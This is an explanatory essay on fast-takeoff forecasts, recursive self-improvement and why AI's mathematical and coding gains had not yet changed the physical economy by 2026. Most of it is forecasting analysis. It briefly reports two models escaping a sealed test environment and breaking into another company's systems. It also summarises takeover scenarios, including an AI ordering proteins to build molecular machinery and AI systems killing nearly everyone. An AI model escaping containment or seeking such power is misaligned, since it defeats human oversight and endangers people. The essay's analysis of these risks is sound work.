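# Fast-takeoff forecasts and the slow change of the physical world

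## The forecast and the puzzle

A fast-takeoff forecast is a prediction that once artificial intelligence reaches roughly human ability, AI systems will take over improving AI and far surpass human ability within days or months. People who make such forecasts expect these systems to remake the physical world soon afterwards, with new medicines, new factories and robots that build more robots. The idea dates from the early 1960s. It has shaped much of the worry about AI safety, because such a quick change would leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

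By the middle of 2026 the forecast looked half right. AI models were solving research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades, and they wrote software at a professional standard. Yet people still commuted to work, sat in front of a screen and earned a salary, and growth and employment figures had not changed dramatically. Many people who follow the technology closely found this odd. If they had known a few years earlier what AI would be able to do, they would have expected the world to change far more.

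Part of the explanation, as the technology writer Steve Newman (2026) observes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, is that virtually all of the visible progress has been in knowledge work, which can take place inside a computer. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, examines what holds up progress outside the computer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had speculated that better-designed drugs might shorten clinical trials to about a year. Teslo answers that the biggest barriers to progress are rarely a shortage of intelligence.

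### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the forecasts comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good first presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to the blog post *Good 1964*, and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

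According to Good, the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether it does depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale, and every later round yields half the gain of the round before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If every round instead yields a little more than the last, the total has no ceiling.

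Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, but it shows that the pace depends on how long each round takes as well as on what it returns, which Good's paragraph leaves out. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting software will improve much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory,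 even if each round brings the same gain.

Two terms come from this argument. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capabilities rise at a rapidly increasing rate. AI has already contributed to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. When OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026, it described the model as having been "instrumental in creating itself". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the threshold of concern much higher, at systems that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development.

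### Three claims that come apart

Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, and that the intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The date was wrong. The prediction about society is a separate claim, because his argument about machines designing machines does not concern roads, hospitals or power stations.

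Forecasts in this tradition usually claim that AI will improve itself quickly, that it will become far more intelligent than people, and that the physical world will then change quickly. Any of these claims could be true without the others. AI might improve itself quickly but level off not far above the best human experts, as it would if intelligence has diminishing returns. A machine far more intelligent than people might still have to wait months for the results of an experiment. And an economy could grow far faster without any mind smarter than a person. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human brains as skilled workers. Hanson concluded that such an economy would double in months, though he did not model any mind smarter than existing humans.

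When Yudkowsky describes an intelligence explosion that reaches the physical world, he has to add a step beyond self-improvement. His AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. The laboratory work could fail even if the AI improved itself exactly as he describes.

Economists and computer scientists often misunderstand each other for this reason. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products and workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform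 people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap at least partly to the wording of the questions. That seems right, since a machine better than people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Even so, the answers suggest that experts expect an ability to be put to use much later than it first exists.

### Fast and slow takeoff

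*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond people. Writers have differed on how quick it must be to count as fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. A coarser division, with fast meaning days to months and slow meaning years or more, suits the later debate better. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured something slightly different, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

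These definitions all rest on judging what AI is able to do, and people disagree about that even with the system in front of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in February 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.)

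Even the slow version would be a dramatic acceleration. Output growing at a rate *g* per year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, close to the world economy's growth in recent decades, it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four takes about 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore involves four years of growth at roughly six times the recent rate before output first doubles within a single year.

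AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, looked for times when the world economy doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, but if they are roughly right, a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

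Christiano expected the slower path because people usually manage to build a worse version of a thing before the good one, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would already be very valuable. His slow takeoff therefore brings large effects earlier than a fast one would. Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued about this at length. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The quiet economy of 2026 is therefore awkward for gradualists as well, since they expected AI to visibly change the economy before it became overwhelmingly capable.

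The test has a flaw, which *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then goes from 100 to 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and no earlier four-year stretch contains a doubling. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although the AI part grew at a constant rate. Total output grows by only about 6% in the first year, which gives little hint of a doubling three years later.

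### What AI can do in December 2026

*Expert-level performance* means matching or beating trained specialists on defined tasks. AI has clearly reached it in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

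AI has improved at programming at a similar pace. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take people nearly five hours. A year later, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A job involves much more than a defined task. In a defined task, someone has already chosen the conjecture or written the specification, and a proof or a test suite shows whether the answer is right. Much paid work is neither clearly specified nor quick to check, and a large part of it requires manual work.

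AI is nowhere near expert level across the full range of physical work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year. But *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the most advanced systems can perform complex tasks they have seen before and are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. One of the more hopeful results in that report is a robot that came close to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on the task. Public demonstrations are a poor guide to what robots can do. In Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026), Chris Matthieu of RealSense, a company that makes cameras for robots, says that most of the humanoids people see are either controlled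 remotely by a person or follow very specific paths and chores.

Production is still growing. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that makers worldwide shipped 16,500 humanoids between July and September 2026, about four and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. According to the guide, most humanoids today are research and showpiece machines or early factory and warehouse workers. Shipments on that scale are better evidence of what manufacturers expect than of what the robots can do.

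### Whether the explosion has begun

Some people think the takeoff is already under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and so cause rapid progress that people may struggle to control. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

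Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed six days later, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They use the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. They argue that today's models do neither. Training fixes a model's internal numbers, called weights, and nothing the model does afterwards changes them, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. A smarter model needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. They also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake people, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

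Model weights are indeed fixed while a model runs, but this matters little to Good's argument, because his machine designs a successor and does not need to alter itself while running. Riemer and Peter concede that models already help to generate training data and write code for the systems around them. Their better objection is that people still start each round of this work. Altman's remark does not establish how much of AI research people still have to do, though this can be measured.

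Their doubt about the ladder is harder to answer if "smarter than people" must mean a single score on one scale. Good's definition avoids this difficulty by requiring superiority in *every* intellectual activity, so a system that fails at things children can do does not meet it. AI in December 2026 is expert at a wide and growing range of mental tasks but still falls short of the machine Good described. Altman claims more than that, but AI is already capable enough that we should explain why the world looks unchanged.

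Several separate steps lie between a better AI model and a visible change in the physical world. AI has to speed up AI research, and its reasoning has to produce new knowledge about the world. People or machines have to build the chips, power stations, factories and robots. Gains on particular tasks have to add up to higher total output, firms and households have to adopt what works, and the change has to be large enough for statisticians to detect. Forecasters had reasons to expect all of this to happen quickly.

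## Why forecasters expected rapid physical change

Good's argument ends with a very intelligent machine. To get from there to new medicines and factories, later forecasters had to add claims about how soon the machine would improve, what it could find out and how it would get things built. No single author set out the whole case, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that is as good as they are at designing intelligent machines, and it will design a better one (Good).
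2. Intelligence can rise far above the human level, and the gains do not shrink much on the way up (Eliezer Yudkowsky, followed by Nick Bostrom).
3. Each round of improvement is short, because digital minds run fast, copy easily and can spread onto computers that already exist (Vernor Vinge on speed, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on copying and spare computers).
4. A shortage of good thinking is the main thing that holds back science and technology, so much better thinkers will make discoveries much sooner (Vinge).
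5. Some technology exists that a mind could design almost entirely by reasoning, start with equipment already on sale, and then use to build more of itself (Yudkowsky, drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler).

The claims about minds are enough to predict an intelligence explosion, but predicting rapid physical change also requires assuming that research is limited by a shortage of thinking and that construction is quick once a design exists.

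### Vinge on the speed of thought

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers alone or from people working closely with computers and networks, which he thought was very likely easier. He argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can imagine the results and drop bad ideas before trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Developments that had seemed a million years away might then arrive within a century.

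Imagining a trial can replace running it only if the thinker already knows how the thing being tested behaves. An engineer can test a bridge on paper because somebody once measured the strength of steel. Vinge does not discuss how a faster mind would get measurements that nobody has taken. He asks what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after superhuman intelligence arrives, and answers, "I have only analogies to point to".

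He also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. The superhuman minds he imagined would think better as well as faster. Without them, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to how many people would describe 2026. He took the idea from the biologist Gunther Stent.

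### Yudkowsky on apes and spare computers

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean self-improvement so fast that it resembles an explosion.

Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence could rise well past the human level came largely from evolution. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he observed that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have brains with broadly similar anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a standard primate of the same body size, yet only humans have science and cities. If fairly small changes to a brain can have such large effects, a few changes to an AI might too. An AI could also change much faster. The brains of human ancestors took around five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread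 onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

He called this evidence weak, since five million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to accumulate. In 2013 Yudkowsky added a better argument, that the record of human ancestors shows no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each further gain in intelligence, as it would have if returns were falling steeply. Evolution also works blindly, so an engineer who understood minds ought to do better.

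Forecasters based their case for rapid change on computing power. A processor of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky suspected that the world already had more than enough computing power and lacked only the right programs. Writers call this unused capacity a *hardware overhang*. Whoever found the right program could immediately run it on many machines, and the speed of serious thought would jump. He thought ten thousand times more computing power would be a considerable gain even if it made self-improvement only ten times faster. By 2013 he put less weight on raw speed, noting that humans became the dominant species without evolving the fastest neurons.

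Yudkowsky concluded from this that an AI improving itself would either stall or improve very rapidly. When a process's output feeds its own growth, a smooth climb over several years would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he found implausible. One reader objected that the simplest equation for reinvested growth, dy/dt = my, gives a smooth curve for any value of m, so the argument needed an estimate of m. Yudkowsky thought that only a narrow band of the possible rates would seem gradual to people. Another reader replied that an AI would start out inside that band, because people would do the early work and build its parts. AI development has fit this reply so far, since companies have built each generation of models through long human projects and new data centres.

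### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put these ideas in a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His formula, as *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter on takeoff, gives it, is:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort going into making an AI system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. If recalcitrance stays constant and a fixed team of programmers does all the work, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence, and the rise becomes exponential. But if a system that is twice as intelligent is also twice as hard to improve, the two effects cancel and intelligence again rises by the same amount each year.

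Forecasting with the formula therefore requires assumptions about how both quantities change. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well be low around the human level, and that optimisation power would surge as the system began to contribute. He listed advantages of digital minds, including that they can be copied, edited and given more memory and processing power. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that a village idiot and Einstein may be close together on a scale that includes superintelligence, even though people see a great distance between them. An AI could therefore pass from one to the other quickly. None of this can be entered into the formula as numbers, because Bostrom does not define intelligence in a measurable way.

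Bostrom judged that a system that went through an intelligence explosion would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The physical effects would follow from that lead. His takeover scenario, like Yudkowsky's, uses advanced nanotechnology.

Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI could improve suddenly by reading the internet or by moving onto more hardware. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked why its builders would not have used both already, on the way to human level. Companies did use both early with language models, training them on a large share of the public web with enormous clusters of chips long before the models could do expert work. Another participant called the chapter's case for a faster takeoff "weak". Each of these sudden gains could occur only once, so the argument had to rely on a huge increase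 in optimisation power, and Bostrom gave no estimate of its size.

Some of the overhang remained, because training a large model takes far more computing than running it once. The chips that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it, and the newer forecasts depend heavily on this.

### Building without a supply chain

A mind that thinks quickly still needs a way to make things, and the early forecasts usually relied on *molecular manufacturing* for this. In this proposed technology, tiny machines would assemble products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Drexler had worked out many of its engineering principles, but nobody had built it.

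In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a molecular factory would matter so much because it could improve without waiting for suppliers. A company that wrote better software in 2008 still bought its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and those suppliers improved at their own pace. A molecular factory that could also make solar cells would supply its own energy and take its raw materials from its surroundings, so every improvement would feed straight into the next. In his example, a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let anyone take over the world, because it depends on a supply chain of chip factories, but a molecular factory with a full library of designs might.

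In the same post, Yudkowsky makes two large concessions. The first is that machines gain the ability to copy themselves in stages. They might make 25% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and even at 99% the whole process still depends on one expensive chip. The second is that design would stay hard after manufacturing became easy. Computers already follow instructions exactly, yet it takes millions of programmers to make them do what people want. He was therefore willing to believe that molecular manufacturing might arrive gradually, with no country gaining a sudden lead.

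Hanson commented that Yudkowsky was at last laying out "the heart of" his argument. Yudkowsky's post explains why growth would be explosive once self-copying factories existed, but it gives much less reason to think that an AI could quickly produce the first one.

### Hanson's rival forecast

Hanson expected growth across the whole economy, with no single machine or team far ahead of everyone else. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its tools, use them to make better ones, and keep going in secret until it can take over most industries. He pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out. He counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

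The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It would be hard to find a team with a better head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.

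He also gave reasons why leaders seldom stay far ahead. Competitors copy what they can see, firms that share technical standards can copy each other more easily, and firms that buy from one another share the gains. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, because knowledge had become harder to keep secret.

Yudkowsky answered that none of these cases involved a system improving its own ability to improve. Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, while an AI would improve its own intelligence. This difference weakens the Engelbart example as evidence about how fast AI could improve, but it weakens Hanson's point about small insights less. An AI that designs a new kind of factory will still need to know many practical details, many of which are in the heads and habits of people who run factories.

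*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likens the AI revolution Hanson expected to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which people improved technologies over decades or centuries. But according to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that by the end of it, world output would double somewhere between every month and every year. Doubling every month would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could know the next doubling time so precisely from a handful of past changes in growth. He seems right, since so few cases can support only a very rough guess.

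### Christiano's case for a gradual path

Paul Christiano accepted that AI would eventually transform the economy very quickly. But in his 2018 case for a slow takeoff, he argued that cruder but still valuable AI would come first and would change the world a great deal before anyone built a much stronger system.

Christiano thought the best counterargument was the comparison with chimpanzees, which are far less useful than humans. If the last AI before the powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the powerful one would arrive in an unprepared world. He answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or working in large groups, and that human technology came almost as a side effect. Companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so the AI just below human level should be worth a lot of money.

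The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. If a powerful AI can improve itself, a somewhat weaker one can too, but more slowly, and it will have started earlier. Christiano acknowledged that technology sometimes jumps, and nuclear weapons were the biggest example he knew of, but he saw no comparably strong reason to expect a jump in AI.

Yudkowsky replied that earlier versions of an invention often exist without mattering much. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He gave a recent example, the second version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods but had barely affected the outside world. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and procedures took up most of the time after that. He expected society to look much the same until AI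 passed some threshold.

This exchange bears on why the physical world looks so little changed in 2026. Christiano expects visible economic change to arrive early, while Yudkowsky's view allows for very little until late. But the vaccine example can also count against a rapid transformation. If approval and manufacture take most of the time now, better design will save little time until something shortens those steps too, and Yudkowsky has to assume that a powerful enough AI would find a way around them.

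### Robots and factories replace nanotechnology

By the early 2020s the forecasts had become more detailed and a little slower. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Assuming human-level AI arrived by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that the move from 20% to all jobs would take less than a year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

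Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of this newer kind in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The forecast begins with AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that once AI could do an AI researcher's job, a company could run the equivalent of many millions of researchers on the chips it already owned, and that they might then make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year or less.

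He expected physical change to come after that. He regarded robotics as mainly a software problem, which the automated researchers could solve. AI managers would first replace human managers in factories and direct human workers, and robots would later take over. He suggested that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Several doublings a year would be far faster, close to the middle of Hanson's range.

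In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned a similar forecast into a story with dates. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people to write the story. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

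The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its rivals and customers struggle with unreliable AI assistants, while specialised coding agents quietly become useful. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model with 200 times the computing used for GPT-4. It focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2027 its models write code better than any human programmer. By the autumn they are better AI researchers than any human, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

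Apart from the data centres, very little in the physical world changes until then. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where AI systems can direct the building of robots and factories without the usual bureaucracy. Companies convert car plants to make robots. The story has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control, and by 2029 robots are common and many diseases have cures. In the other, the robot economy keeps spreading until the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

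*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This claim covers a century's worth of inventions but leaves open how soon people could build and use them.

| Forecast | What sets it off | Speed | Physical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Any superhuman intelligence, whether a computer, a network or people enhanced by technology | A "post-human" era within days or months | Left open, as beyond prediction |
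| Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | An AI whose self-improvement does not level off | Seconds to years to reach superintelligence | Molecular manufacturing soon afterwards, then much faster computers |
| Hanson, 1998–2008 | Computers that run copies of human brains | World output doubling every month to every year | Very rapid growth across the whole economy |
| Bostrom, 2014 | An AI that does most of the work of improving itself | Probably minutes to years, though possibly decades | Advanced technology that lets one project dominate the world |
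| Christiano, 2018 | A series of AI systems, each more useful than the last | Output doubling in four years before it first doubles in one | Large economic changes before very powerful AI exists |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Automated AI research | A decade of progress in algorithms within about a year | Factories run by robots, with growth of 30% a year or more |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Automated AI research at one leading company | Under a year from superhuman programming to superintelligence | Robot factories from 2028 and common robots by 2029 |

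The newer forecasts are easier to check than the older ones because people know roughly how long it takes to build a car plant, while nobody can say how long it would take to invent molecular manufacturing. The shift from molecular manufacturing to robot factories also makes the physical stage slower, because the factories need land, metal, electricity and machine tools. In *AI 2027*, robot design advances quickly, but buying and assembling equipment holds up production.

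### From thinking to building

Forecasters argued least for the step from superior thinking to rapid construction. Good does not mention it in his paragraph, and Vinge offers only analogies. Yudkowsky treats it most carefully, in a few pages where he argues both sides of whether fast thought would be much use without fast instruments and hands.

He begins with the case against his own view. Computers have improved much faster than sensors and robots. If that continued, fast-thinking machine researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for equipment to run their experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, would still be short of telescope time. Mathematics, by contrast, needs almost nothing except thought, and AI's greatest successes by 2026 have come in fields of that kind.

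Yudkowsky then argues that most research is closer to mathematics than to astronomy, in that human thinking is usually what limits its pace. He cites as evidence that many laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a large telescope idle. But laboratory staff do manual work as well as thinking. A closed laboratory shows that people are the scarce resource, but not which of these two kinds of work is the limit.

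If equipment did become the main constraint, he argues, investors would spend heavily on improving it. He concedes that building a new instrument takes longer than rewriting a program, and that the delay might prevent a very fast takeoff. But he suggests that molecular manufacturing could avoid this delay, and writes that it would be "liable to follow very soon thereafter" if an AI could work out the structure of proteins by thought alone.

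That condition was nearly met by the early 2020s, when AlphaFold 2 could accurately predict the structures of many proteins, but molecular manufacturing has not followed. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was describing a superintelligence that would go on to design new molecular machines, whereas AlphaFold is a specialised tool. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so its success partly reflects earlier physical work rather than thought alone.

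Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might well spend some time waiting for the physical world, but that the wait "may not seem very large from outside". He did not estimate how long it would be. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* had asked how much research and development time goes to human thinking and how much to running software, simulations and physical experiments. The larger the share that goes to experiments and construction, the less time a faster mind can save.

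## How AI speeds up AI research

AI research suits a fast mind better than almost any other field. Its experiments run on computers, many of them end in a clear score, and a company can put an improved model to work almost as soon as its training ends. The newer forecasts therefore begin with the *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves the algorithms and training of AI on a fixed stock of chips. (AI can also help people to design and make better chips, but each round of that takes years.)

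The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do AI research and runs many copies of it. The copies look for ways to get more from the same chips, such as cleaner training data, faster code or a better model design. They test their ideas in small training runs and keep what works. The next model then needs less computing to reach the same ability, so the company can run more copies or train a more capable model, and the new copies continue the research.

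Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level in this work at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who can see AI research being automated from inside their companies but also have a stake in how people think about it.

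Software efficiency was already improving quickly when people did nearly all the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year in image recognition since 2012, and perhaps sixfold a year for recent models. At those rates, efficiency doubles every five to eight months. Most of the improvement came from many small changes.

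### Returns to research

Each improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists express this with a short equation. Let *S* be software efficiency and *E* the research effort going into it:

**growth rate of S = k × E × S^(−1/r)**

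Here *k* is a constant and *r* is the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The last term makes progress harder as *S* rises. If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows whatever the value of *r*. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), which rises with *S* when *r* is above 1 and falls when *r* is below 1.

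Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. The next doubling is 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as hard, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 79%, as long. The doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 29 months. In theory, software efficiency therefore grows without limit within that time. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling is about 2.38 times as hard as the one before, so it takes 19% longer. Progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes more than two years.

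| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Efficiency has no limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | 60 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 26 months | 29 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | Just under 21 months | Just over 21 months |

Chan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half if those values held after AI took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress.

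These estimates are very uncertain because they come from limited data and simple models. They also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the apparent return to human effort may therefore be a return to extra chips, and that part would disappear if AI had to keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips.

### Why no real system follows the curve to its end

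With *r* at 1.5, the tenth doubling in the example takes about three weeks, the twentieth a little over two days and the thirtieth about five hours. But Chan and colleagues note that a leading model's training run can now last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model with further training, and more efficient methods would shorten the main run. Nobody knows how much time either approach can save, but a training run that lasts minutes would be very different from any that companies do today.

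In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August, Ord (2026) showed why this delay matters so much to the mathematics. The usual equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. Real feedback loops move in steps, because a better system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. It plays the same part as the delay between neutrons in Fermi's pile.

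If every round of AI research takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite gain, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Growth could still be very fast. A score that squared itself every three months would go from 2 to 65,536 in a year.

A *singularity* in the mathematical sense, where the curve goes straight up at some date, requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the generations add up to a finite time. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop should normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity,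 which economic models had made look like a rare exception.

This does little to reassure anyone worried about a fast takeoff, since a thousandfold gain in two years would be just as hard to manage whether or not a singularity followed. Ord's result is more useful for understanding what will set the pace. Once thinking takes little time, the loop can go no faster than its slowest remaining step. Even before that, returns may fall as the software approaches the best that a given chip can do. Genewein and colleagues point out that very rapid growth in natural systems normally slows into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this will happen for AI.

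### Whether scarce chips block the loop

AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. A million copies of such a system sharing one company's data centres would each have very little computing power for experiments. Yudkowsky's example of astronomers short of telescope time fits AI research quite well if a useful experiment takes a large part of a data centre.

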